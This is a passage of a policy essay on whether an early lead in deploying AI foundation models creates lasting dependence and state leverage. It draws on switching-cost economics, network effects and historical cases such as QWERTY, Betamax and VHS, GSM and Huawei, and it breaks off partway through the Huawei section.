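# Does an Early Lead in Deploying AI Models Create Lasting Dependence?

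## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and other people use for many tasks, from writing software to answering tax questions. Claude, GPT and the Chinese family Qwen are foundation models. Deployment means putting such a model into use by customers or governments, as distinct from training it. Deploying it requires chips, data centres and cloud services to run the model, and applications through which people use it. Together with the model, these layers make up the AI stack.

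Most countries own little of that stack and import or rent the rest. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), reports that the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 per cent, and that only 32 countries have AI-specific data centres. Many officials and companies believe that the first mover, the supplier whose product spreads before its rivals' do, will be hard to displace, and that its home state will gain lasting political power over the countries that depend on it. This belief has shaped American export policy since 2025, and officials also offer it as a reason not to slow AI development.

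### The claim in its advocates' words

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. On the web page introducing it, the White House's *AI Action Plan*, the administration claimed that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain economic and security benefits. In the third part of the plan, which the AI policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration proposed exporting the whole American AI stack to every country willing to join an American alliance. It warned that failing to meet foreign demand would be "an unforced error" that sent those countries to America's rivals. The administration hoped to turn a present advantage into "an enduring global alliance", but it would take evidence to show that such an alliance would last.

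In September 2025, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said of winning the AI race that "the metric is market share". He suggested measuring it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, though Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) cautioned that tokens are hard to count, especially on Chinese systems. He also told a Washington audience that the administration saw "an insurmountable lead" within reach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025).

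David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, said at a conference in June 2025 that he would call it winning if American technology made up 80 per cent of the world's computing power for AI in five years' time, MeriTalk reported. Later that year he discussed the Global South, where he saw China selling Huawei chips together with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a post quoted in AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), he wrote that unless Washington made the American stack just as easy to buy, "we will forfeit this technology race in large parts of the world".

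Krishnan and Sacks counted different things. A bank in Jakarta that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips adds to the American share of computing power, but also to the Chinese share of tokens when tokens are grouped by the model that produced them.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, cites the Chinese telecom manufacturer Huawei as the historical precedent. During the first Trump administration, he asked minister after minister to "rip and replace" Huawei equipment and found them unwilling to buy the Western alternative. He thinks AI is the more serious case because governments will feed their tax and health records into models to run public services.

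Kratsios has given two accounts of the Huawei years, however, and they support different conclusions. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank, he blamed the American side for never assembling packages that a foreign ministry could easily buy. Six days earlier, according to the summary in Meridian's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he drew the lesson that many countries found Huawei's equipment too cumbersome to replace once they had it. Only the second account is about dependence. If the problem was the lack of a good American offer, one made late might still have won, and being first matters much less.

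Analysts outside government have put the claim more strongly than the officials. Muhaj and Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, argue that power goes to the ecosystem that is most widely adopted and most deeply integrated into business and government, and that switching costs rise once a system is embedded at scale. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* argues that the great power that produces tokens most effectively will end up at "the commanding heights of a new international system". A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls cheap Chinese models a distraction and argues that the United States will stay dominant as long as it controls the infrastructure underneath them.

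Others apply the same reasoning to China. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026) that Chinese open-source models were "another example of the Huawei strategy", since China can supply the models and often the infrastructure at little or no cost. By contrast, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the idea that Washington can "lock in" its advantage as a myth that assumes governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to US-controlled technology.

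### Three steps that can fail separately

The claim runs together three propositions:

1. Early deployment wins users.
2. Those users stay.
3. Their dependence gives the supplier's home state leverage, that is, the ability to change another state's conduct by threatening to withhold something it depends on.

The first fails if buyers wait, or if a later and cheaper product takes most of the market before the early one has spread. The second fails if early users later leave. The third can fail even if the first two hold completely. Suppose a ministry downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, and uses it for ten years. The developer has won and kept a user, but the developer's government still cannot switch the model off.

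The third step also depends little on the second. A hospital system that could move to another supplier in eighteen months, and would gladly do so, is still exposed to a threat that takes effect tomorrow. Leverage depends on how quickly the user can find a substitute, not on how long the user would otherwise have stayed, so advocates are wrong to cite long customer relationships as evidence of political power.

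A claim like this is also less likely to be true than it seems, because all three steps must hold. If each step has a 70 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the whole claim has about a 34 per cent chance.

Each step also has to hold at a particular layer of the stack. Huawei's 5G hardware comes tied to Huawei's software, so a country that buys the hardware also gets the software. The commentary in AI Frontiers objects to the Huawei comparison mainly because AI chips are general-purpose, so a customer with American chips can run any model on them, including Chinese ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the related argument that selling chips to China helps to improve Chinese models. Gaining market share at one layer, such as chips, may therefore mean losing it at the next, such as models.

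### Why users might stay

Economists developed most of the vocabulary long before foundation models existed. A switching cost is everything a user must spend or lose to change supplier: money, time, retraining, rebuilt software and lost data. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. The effect is direct in a telephone network, where every new subscriber is someone else to call, and indirect for a computer, where more owners attract more software. Lock-in occurs when users stay with a supplier they would leave if switching were free. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), the standard survey of the subject, describes lock-in as "seldom absolute", a qualification that policy writing tends to drop. Users may also escape it in part by multi-homing, which means using several competing suppliers at once.

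Advocates of the claim point to several mechanisms for AI, the most concrete of which is the workflow. A company that builds its customer service around one model writes instructions suited to that model, connects it to internal databases, and tests the system until it is reliable. Switching to a different model may mean redoing much of this work. Stored memory has a similar effect on a smaller scale. An assistant with two years of notes on a user's projects and preferences is more useful than a new one without them, unless the user can transfer the notes.

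Skills create dependence more slowly, as engineers learn one supplier's tools and carry the habit from job to job. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, notes that Huawei has promised to train 300,000 Pakistanis and 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, and that American firms run similar programmes on a different stack. Long data-centre contracts create dependence most directly. The agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates that Krishnan held up as a model commits the regional partners to build data centres aligned with the United States and to buy American-made chips, an investment that would be expensive to abandon.

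Usage data can create a network effect. If a supplier learns from its users' questions and corrections, each additional user improves the product for all the others, and a rival with few users cannot catch up by cutting its price. The other mechanisms are mainly switching costs, although a large pool of trained engineers is partly a network effect too, since it makes the product more attractive to the next firm choosing a supplier.

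The two forces lead to different predictions about an early lead. The case for moving first is strongest when network effects are strong. Farrell and Klemperer find that competition in such markets is unstable at first and sensitive to chance, and that the market later "tips" to one supplier, after which entry is hard. In these markets, early adopters' preferences count for more than later adopters'.

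Switching costs alone have a less dramatic effect. A supplier with a large installed base (the users and equipment it already has in place) is tempted to keep its price high and profit from customers who cannot easily leave. If it has to charge new customers the same price, a newcomer can undercut it and win them. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls this the "fat-cat" effect, which tends to shrink large market shares and increase small ones.

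A supplier can keep every customer and still lose market share if the market grows. Suppose it has 80 of the 100 users in a young market. The market then triples, and the supplier keeps all its users but wins only a quarter of the 200 newcomers. It now has 130 of 300 users, so its share has fallen from 80 to 43 per cent. In a market that is still growing fast, the claim therefore depends on network effects or on the first mover continuing to win new customers on merit.

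Sharma takes the danger of dependence on China seriously but judges that the dependence is "shallow" at present, because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is not yet tied to its supplier. Sharma worries that the dependence will deepen without anybody having decided on it if customised models, software tools and trained engineers accumulate around one family of models faster than users can migrate.

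### When a user leaves

A simple rule connects these mechanisms to behaviour. Let *g* be the yearly gain from changing supplier, *T* the number of years the gain will last, and *C* the switching cost. The user leaves when

*g* × *T* > *C*.

A firm that would spend $2 million to migrate from one model to another, and would then save $0.8 million a year, breaks even after two and a half years. Moving is worthwhile over three years, when it saves $2.4 million, but over two years it saves only $1.6 million, so the firm would keep its current model. A firm that discounts future savings will be more reluctant to move. At 10 per cent a year, with savings arriving at each year's end, three years of savings are worth $1.99 million today, slightly less than the cost of migrating.

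So the same migration cost can keep one firm with its supplier but not another, depending largely on *T*. Rapid progress in AI can both encourage and discourage switching. A better model raises *g*, but if a still better one is likely within the year, the gain from moving to this one may not last long enough to cover *C*. A user in that position does best to reduce *C*, for instance by multi-homing. If the firm in the example already sends part of its work to the second supplier, and completing the move would cost only $0.5 million, the saving covers the cost in under eight months.

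The rule also implies that the incumbent can charge up to *C*/*T* a year more than an equally good rival before the user switches. With a $2 million switching cost, that is $1 million a year over a two-year horizon, or $0.4 million a year over a five-year horizon. Firms compete fiercely for early customers partly because they foresee this advantage. But a supplier's power to overcharge a foreign ministry does not by itself give the supplier's government a say in that ministry's foreign policy.

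A government that threatens to cut users off weakens the lock-in on which its threat depends. Suppose the firm comes to believe that it has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing access to its present supplier, and that the disruption would cost it $3 million. Moving to a supplier without that risk is then worth another $0.3 million a year, which raises the yearly gain from $0.8 million to $1.1 million. The migration now pays for itself over two years, which it did not do before. Muhaj and Kennedy, who support exports, also warn that buyers of infrastructure do not commit critical systems to suppliers whose access rules are unstable.

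The rule's main weakness is that it assumes each user decides alone. Where network effects are strong, a user may gain nothing by moving unless many others move too, and *g* can be negative for the first to leave even when everyone would be better off on the rival product. Farrell and Klemperer describe these barriers as "collective switching costs", which a calculation for a single firm will miss.

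### When dependence gives leverage

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a work of political science, is the usual reference for the third step (this is Henry Farrell, not the economist Joseph Farrell). It starts from networks, such as banks exchanging payment messages, computers exchanging data, and manufacturers exchanging parts. As such a network grows, newcomers tend to connect to the points that already have the most connections, because those offer the most benefit. A few points become hubs that much of the traffic has to pass through. Firms build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but the state with legal authority over them gains a political instrument that nobody set out to create.

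A state that controls a network's hub can use it in two ways. It can collect information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or it can deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2018, for example, the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, many of which applied to foreign firms with no presence in the United States. The sanctions had force largely because of America's importance to the global financial network.

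To do this, a state must control a hub and also have domestic institutions that let it give the order. Farrell and Newman illustrate this by comparing two networks. In financial messaging, the United States could compel the central body, SWIFT, to hand over information and cut off other countries' banks, but it needed its allies' agreement. On the internet, the United States could act alone to compel its companies to hand over information, but it had no institutions for demanding that they shut another country out.

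A chokepoint here means an input or service that few suppliers control and that users cannot quickly replace. Market share is a poor guide to whether one exists. A country whose firms sell 80 per cent of the world's wheat flour has little leverage if mills elsewhere can raise their output within weeks. A country can have a great deal of leverage with only a small share of a large industry, if one of its firms is the only one that can make a part every factory needs. Farrell and Newman consider their pattern unlikely to appear in trade in commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Even if American firms reach the targets set by Krishnan's metric and Sacks's 80 per cent, that would therefore not establish the third step.

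How a user gets access to the technology matters as much as who supplies it. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off access the same day. A chip generally keeps working after delivery, but the supplier still controls repairs, software updates and access to the next generation. Developers cannot take back open weights once they have released them, which analysts at Rhodium Group count among the reasons open weights have become so attractive. Sharma's reply is that countries still depend on the developer for future releases. That seems right for users who need to stay near the frontier, but it applies much less to a tax office that is satisfied with last year's model.

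Kratsios's fear about government records is an example of the panopticon effect. A foreign supplier that can read a country's tax and health data has a kind of power over that country, even if the supplier never threatens to withdraw its services and the country could switch suppliers within a month. This concern is serious, but evidence about lock-in will not settle it.

### Four questions for every case

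History offers cases in which one supplier's product spread early and others came to depend on it. Each case allows four questions:

1. How long did the early supplier keep its place?
2. What did leaving cost, for those who left or tried to?
3. Could a state exploit the dependence, and did it?
4. How did the dependent side respond?

A supplier that leads for twenty years may simply have had the best product for twenty years. Lock-in explains its lead only if users wanted to switch but found it too difficult or expensive. The market for foundation models is only a few years old, so it can provide evidence on how difficult and expensive switching is and how often users do it, but it cannot yet show whether a lead lasts a generation. That evidence has to come from older technologies, which may differ from foundation models in relevant ways.

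The third question requires separate answers about whether a state could coerce another and whether it did. A state may hold a chokepoint for decades without using it, because it is cautious or has had no dispute that called for it, so the absence of coercion does not prove the absence of leverage. A cutoff counts as successful leverage only if it changes what the other side does. A state that withholds a product and gets no concession has only imposed a cost, often on its own exporters as well.

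The fourth question, and the one that statements of the claim most often leave out, is what users can do to avoid dependence. They can stockpile supplies, build their own substitutes, or pay for a second supplier they hardly need. Song and colleagues advise governments to insist on interoperable systems, so that they can replace one component without replacing the rest, and to keep fallback options for critical services. Sharma reports that the developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models already mix American and Chinese base models deliberately, to avoid depending on either country.

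## Technical standards: QWERTY, video cassettes and mobile phones

A technical standard is a specification that lets separately made products work together, such as a keyboard layout or the radio signals that pass between a phone and a mast. Economists developed much of the argument that early leads last by studying standards, and policy writers now extend it to AI. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that setting standards can solidify a country's technological leadership and keep its companies ahead in foreign markets. They fear that cheap Chinese open-weight models will entrench Chinese standards.

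### How chance can pick a winner

The usual model of this process comes from W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which the economist first circulated as a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Users arrive one at a time, in random order. Each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them that day, and keeps it for good. Suppose there are equal numbers of two types of user, A-fans and B-fans:

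| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| A-fans | 10 + number of A users | 7 + number of B users |
| B-fans | 7 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

At first everyone chooses their favourite, so the lead shifts back and forth with the order of arrival. If several B-fans happen to come early and put B three users ahead, an A-fan values the two technologies equally. One more B-fan makes the lead four, so A-fans also prefer B. For example, if A has no users and B has four, an A-fan values A at 10 and B at 11. From then on everybody chooses B, each choice lengthens B's lead, and A never gains another user.

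Nothing in the users' tastes favoured B. Someone who knew every user's preference, but not the order in which they arrived, could predict that one technology would take over but couldn't tell which. From an even start, each has a 50 per cent chance, and the outcome is settled after 16 users on average (if users who value both equally pick their favourite). A technology that starts one user ahead wins 62.5 per cent of the time, one that starts two ahead wins 75 per cent, and one that starts four ahead always wins.

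The result soon becomes expensive to undo. Once B is 20 users ahead, an A-fan needs a subsidy of more than 17 to choose A, and that amount rises with each new user. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies have no effect on a locked-in market.

The winner can also be the worse product. *Path Dependence*, a survey by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, gives one of Arthur's examples, in which all users have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to the first user and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3. After 90 adoptions, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But the first user picks A because it is worth more at that point, and each later user does the same, so B never gets the users it needs to improve.

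Arthur built much of this into his assumptions. His model explains why newcomers follow the crowd, but he assumes that users buy once and never switch. He also assumes that nobody owns or promotes the technologies. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that the owner of a better product could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that people choosing between new technologies often cannot tell which will turn out better.

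For AI, the most important number is how much value each user's choice adds for the next user. A-fans start choosing B when its lead exceeds the strength of their preference for A divided by the value each extra user adds, here 3 ÷ 1. If an extra user added only 0.1, B would need a lead of more than 30, and the race would last 961 users on average instead of 16. Arthur also notes that both technologies can survive if the benefit of extra users levels off.

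### The quarrel over the keyboard

Arthur's best-known example is QWERTY, the standard layout of English-language keyboards. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged an alphabetical keyboard because the typebars, the metal arms that strike the paper, kept jamming. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, but sales were poor, and David puts the number of QWERTY machines in the United States at little more than 5,000 at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon built typewriters without typebars. Some had a more sensible layout, whose home row had ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

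David argues that touch typing tipped the market toward QWERTY. It appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices then bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

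David went further and claimed that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. The typists' gains in speed supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis attacked this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and again, for general readers, in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). After a long search, they found a copy of the Navy report with a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists received further training on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent. But the Navy scored the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average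 of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak himself was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and by one later account he ran the experiment.

Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University got the opposite result in a 1956 study for the US government. His ten typists practiced on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed more than 25 days to regain their old speed. They then trained further alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster.

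The evidence does not support the idea that QWERTY was a costly mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, though Puffert reports an estimate of about 10 per cent by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. If the advantage is 4 per cent, someone who types for two hours each working day, or about 460 hours a year, would save about 18 hours a year. They would need more than five years to recover the time spent on 100 hours of retraining, so most people who stay with QWERTY are behaving sensibly.

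David's explanation of how the layout spread has held up better. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with the typing schools, which are central to that explanation. Children who have never typed have nothing to relearn, but they still learn QWERTY because other people's keyboards use it. This looks like a real network effect, although the layout it preserves puts its users at little disadvantage.

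More recent research supports Sholes's design. On early typewriters, neighbouring typebars jammed when they rose in quick succession. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, the economist Neil Kay found that a typist copying *A Tale of Two Cities* would have risked a jam once every 860 words with QWERTY, every 27 with Dvorak's layout and every 14 with an alphabetical one. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) treat QWERTY's continued dominance as evidence against lock-in, since software now lets anyone rearrange a computer keyboard. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because lock-in would also explain why a layout that suited the machines of 1873 outlived them, and people who switch layouts still have to relearn how to type.

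QWERTY has lasted about 150 years without giving anyone power over its users. Sholes never patented the layout, so any manufacturer could copy it.

Economists have also tried to create a QWERTY trap in the laboratory. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan put 80 people into groups of four and had them choose repeatedly between two platforms, according to a summary by HKUST (2010), Hossain's university in Hong Kong. The worse platform was usually the only one available for the first third of the time. Once the better one appeared, the groups always ended up on it. The researchers found no exceptions in sixty contests, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Heggedal and Helland (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, repeated the experiment and got the same result, but it disappeared when they raised some payoffs that should not have affected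 a rational player's choice. Four people can also switch much more easily than a million typists, so the laboratory evidence does not settle much.

### Betamax had the head start

Sony launched its home video recorder, Betamax, in 1975, a year before the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) launched VHS. Neither machine could play the other's tapes. According to *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992), Betamax took 58 per cent of the market in 1975–77 but fell behind in 1978, and by 1984 VHS was outselling it four to one. Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988, according to a teaching case from NYU Stern.

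Sony's early lead with Betamax was a large share of a small market. Japan's annual output of home recorders did not pass one million until 1978, and then doubled every year until 1981. Most buyers therefore chose a format after Betamax had lost its lead. Betamax sales kept rising until 1985 while its market share fell.

Cusumano and colleagues mainly blame Betamax's defeat on how Sony treated other manufacturers. Sony began preparing its factory in autumn 1974, before asking JVC and JVC's parent Matsushita to adopt the format, so little was left to negotiate. It would not build machines for other companies to sell under their own names, and it turned Hitachi away in July 1975. JVC supplied machines to its partners and let them help refine the VHS design. By the end of 1976 it had signed up Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and Matsushita, and by 1978 the VHS group had about two-thirds of Japan's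 production capacity.

Playing time mattered too. The first Betamax tapes ran for one hour and VHS tapes for two. Sony caught up within five months, but in February 1977 the American company RCA asked Matsushita for a recorder that could tape a whole football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers to the problem, reached four hours within two months, and won a contract for about 50,000 machines. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the longer tape as the crucial factor and conclude that consumers got the product they preferred. Cusumano and colleagues think that neither format held an advantage in features for long, and that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. On either account, Sony gained little from its one-year head start.

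VHS was already well ahead of Betamax when film rental, the network effect that people usually cite, became a factor. Rental shops in the 1980s stocked more titles for the more common format, which hastened the end of Betamax. *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* (Park, 2004) simulated the American market and found no critical mass beyond which a lead became irreversible.

JVC earned only modestly from the success of VHS. The NYU Stern case attributes this to JVC's open sharing of the technology, which was also a major reason VHS won.

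The Californian company Ampex had kept an early lead for much longer. It invented a video recorder for broadcasters in 1956, had made about 75 per cent of the recorders in use worldwide in 1962, and dominated the broadcast market for two decades. But that market was a few hundred television stations, which one company could supply. Ampex never managed to make a cheap recorder for the home, and its lead among professionals did not help it in the home market.

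### What happens to pioneers in general

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often pioneers succeed. *Pioneer Advantage*, a 1993 paper by the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, took a broader sample of about 500 brands in 50 product categories and used historical records to identify the first company to sell in each. Of these pioneers, 47 per cent failed. Their average market share was 10 per cent, and only 11 per cent still led their category. Companies that led during a market's early growth did much better, though they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

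Earlier studies had put pioneers' average market share at around 30 per cent. Many of them used PIMS, a database in which managers described their own businesses. Companies that had closed could not take part, so the sample left out the failures. If 47 of 100 pioneers end with no market share and the average across all 100 is 10 per cent, leaving out those 47 raises the average to about 19 per cent. Managers of successful businesses may also wrongly think of themselves as pioneers. Chux disposable nappies went on sale decades before Pampers, which many people would name as the first.

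Most of Golder and Tellis's categories were consumer goods with weak network effects, so their study does not refute Arthur, but it is strong evidence against the general belief that whoever comes first usually wins. Even the examples on the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page are companies that overtook earlier rivals: Facebook beat Myspace, and Google beat Yahoo and AltaVista. Arthur's model favours whoever is ahead when the market tips, who need not be the first to arrive.

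### Standards with a government behind them

A phone bought in West Germany in the mid-1980s did not work in France. European telephone authorities had begun work on a common digital system, GSM, in 1982. In 1987 operators from 13 countries agreed to launch it, and the European Community told its members to reserve radio frequencies for it. The first commercial network opened in Finland in 1991. The American government let operators choose their own digital systems, and they split between several incompatible ones. By the late 2000s GSM and its direct successors carried more than four-fifths of the world's mobile connections.

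GSM gave Europeans phones that worked across borders and gave European manufacturers a large home market. Nokia overtook Motorola as the world's biggest phone maker in 1998. But European governments gained no obvious power over the countries that adopted GSM. Anyone could read the specifications, and Motorola, an American company, held many of the essential patents and sold GSM equipment.

Each new generation of technology reopened part of the contest. Third-generation (3G) networks used a radio technique that the American company Qualcomm had brought to market, so European manufacturers had to pay it royalties. But the core of the network carried over from GSM, which made the European-backed version of 3G the natural upgrade for operators that already had GSM. By the fourth generation, even Verizon, an American operator that had used a rival standard, had joined the GSM family, which had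 become a worldwide standard that Europe did not control.

Nokia's success in phones ended sooner. The company sold about 40 per cent of the world's mobile phones in 2008, but agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft in 2013, after Apple and Google had shifted competition to software. Nokia's strong position in the radio standard did not protect it in software competition.

China tried to use the size of its market to displace an established standard. In 2003 it announced that wireless devices sold in the country would have to use WAPI, its own security system for Wi-Fi networks. Foreign manufacturers could obtain the encryption method only by working with designated Chinese companies. Intel said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China, and members of the US cabinet protested. In April 2004, weeks before the deadline, China postponed the rule indefinitely. International standards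 bodies rejected WAPI in 2006. China later pressed phone makers to include it alongside ordinary Wi-Fi, but people kept using ordinary Wi-Fi.

China got further with TD-SCDMA, its own 3G standard, because the state controlled the operators that would buy it. The state-owned company Datang developed the technology with Siemens, and the International Telecommunication Union approved it in 2000 as one of several 3G standards. The government issued no 3G licences until January 2009, which gave TD-SCDMA time to mature but delayed 3G for Chinese users. It then assigned the standard to China Mobile, the largest operator, which had about 190 million 3G customers by the end of 2013. Almost no one abroad adopted TD-SCDMA, and China Mobile's competitors, which used foreign standards, could offer a better choice of phones. The government issued 4G licences in December 2013, so TD-SCDMA was China's newest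 network technology for less than five years.

The move to 4G helped China more than TD-SCDMA had. A Chinese-backed variant, TD-LTE, became part of the worldwide 4G standard, and operators in India and Japan deployed it. China's government had paid for TD-SCDMA, which failed abroad, but the work gave Chinese manufacturers experience and patents that prepared them to compete in the next generation. Huawei went on to become a leading supplier of 5G equipment.

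### What carries over to AI models

Arthur's process needs a network effect that favours one product over its rival, and AI models have only a weak one. People write to them in plain language, so a person who has learned to use Claude can type the same request into GPT or Qwen, and can send the answer to a colleague who uses neither. A company's carefully tuned instructions transfer less well, but the new model can help rewrite them.

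Suppliers also imitate one another's interfaces, the formats in which other software sends requests to a model. DeepSeek accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and Google and Anthropic have offered interfaces compatible with it. For a simple application, a programmer can change supplier by editing a web address, an access key and the name of the model, although the results still need testing. The service OpenRouter offers many companies' models through one such interface. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. This shows that a shared interface can work on a large scale, although much of the increase must reflect the growth of AI use in general, and it does not measure how often users switch.

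Connections to outside tools might have strengthened the leading AI model's position, as film rental did for VHS. A model that works with more calendars, databases and company systems attracts more users, which gives toolmakers a reason to support that model first. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such connections, weakens this effect. Connecting five models to 40 tools can take 200 separate connectors, but with a common format each model and each tool needs to be adapted only once, for a total of 45 adaptations. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced its support the following month. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block, under the non-profit Linux Foundation.

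Arthur's example shows how compatibility weakens lock-in. Suppose that anything built for A's users serves B's users equally well, so that each new user adds 1 to the value of both products. An A-fan then compares 10 plus all users with 7 plus all users, and chooses A however far B is ahead. If compatibility is imperfect, and each user adds 1 to the value of their own product but 0.9 to the rival's, A-fans choose B only when it leads by more than 30 users, compared with more than 3 when the products are incompatible.

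Suppliers may not stay so cooperative. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1985 that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to favour it. All the suppliers that adopted MCP faced strong rivals at the time. If one of them gained a large lead, it could keep its most useful features outside the shared protocol, as suppliers largely do with an assistant's stored memory. MCP could also become hard to replace, much as QWERTY did. But its specification is public, so nobody can withdraw it from a country that uses it.

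Wong and Fedasiuk worry mostly about regulatory standards, meaning government rules on training data, permitted content and registration before release. If many countries copied China's rules, Chinese companies would already comply and American companies would face extra costs. This could happen, but a country can use a Chinese model without adopting those rules. A ministry that downloads Qwen runs it under its own country's law. Until somebody retrains it, however, the model will still handle politically sensitive subjects, such as territorial disputes, as its developer trained it to.

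## Huawei and the cost of replacing telecom equipment

A mobile operator can depend on one manufacturer to keep its network running even though the specifications that 5G equipment must meet are public. These standards let any phone work with any network, but they leave much of the network's internal design to the manufacturer. Since 2018, several governments have tried to remove equipment made by Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE. Their bills and deadlines are an unusually direct measure of the money and time a country needs to replace an established technology supplier.

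### Why operators buy from the same company again

A mobile network has two main parts. The radio access network exchanges signals with phones through antennas, radios and processing units at thousands of sites. The core is a much smaller set of computers that verifies each subscriber's identity, routes calls and data, and records usage for billing. Transport links, mostly optical fibre, connect the two.

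An operator can replace its core network by working in a few buildings and moving subscribers to the new equipment in batches, but replacing the radios means sending a crew to every mast and rooftop, often with a crane, a permit and the landlord's consent. Manufacturers have also traditionally used their own formats for data sent between a radio and its processing unit, so operators usually buy both from one company.

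Early 5G also tied operators to their existing 4G supplier. Most operators launched "non-standalone" 5G, in which a phone first connects to a 4G base station that handles the control signals, while the 5G radio adds capacity. The 4G and 5G equipment must coordinate constantly, and manufacturers had implemented this coordination in different ways. An operator with Huawei 4G that wanted 5G from Ericsson therefore often had to replace its 4G radios as well. Suppose a 5G radio costs €50,000 per site from either company, and replacing the 4G equipment costs another €40,000. Ericsson would have to sell its 5G radio for €10,000 to match Huawei's offer.

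South Korea shows the effect. LG Uplus, the smallest of its three operators, already used Huawei's 4G radios and bought Huawei's 5G radios too. Its two larger rivals had 4G equipment from other manufacturers and bought their 5G equipment from Samsung, Ericsson and Nokia. A later "standalone" form of 5G works without 4G, so an operator's choice of 5G supplier depends less on who supplied its 4G equipment.

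Service contracts and loans can also tie an operator to its supplier. Under a long service contract, the supplier maintains the network, updates its software and sometimes runs it day to day, so the operator's own engineers know less and less about it. Chinese state banks also lent to Huawei's foreign customers. The China Development Bank set up a $10 billion credit line for this in 2004 and raised it to $30 billion in 2009. An operator in a poor country could build a network with little money up front, but it then had to repay the debt before it could afford another supplier's equipment.

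Many operators use a form of multi-homing by dividing a country into regions and choosing a different radio supplier for each. This keeps two companies bidding and keeps one network running if the other fails.

### How a latecomer took the market

Huawei entered the mobile network market after other companies were already established. Ren Zhengfei founded it in Shenzhen in 1987, and it had almost no foreign sales for its first decade. According to Rhodium Group, Chinese companies started from zero in the 2000s and now match the combined radio equipment sales of the G7, the EU and their partners. The established companies had the installed base and the engineers, but Lucent merged with Alcatel in 2006, Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, and Motorola sold most of its network business in 2011.

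The Chinese government gave Huawei a protected home market. It reportedly told operators to reserve at least 70 per cent of their 4G equipment purchases, and over 90 per cent of their 5G purchases, for Huawei and ZTE. These guaranteed orders were very large because China has about a billion 5G subscribers, compared with roughly 700 million in the G7 and its partners.

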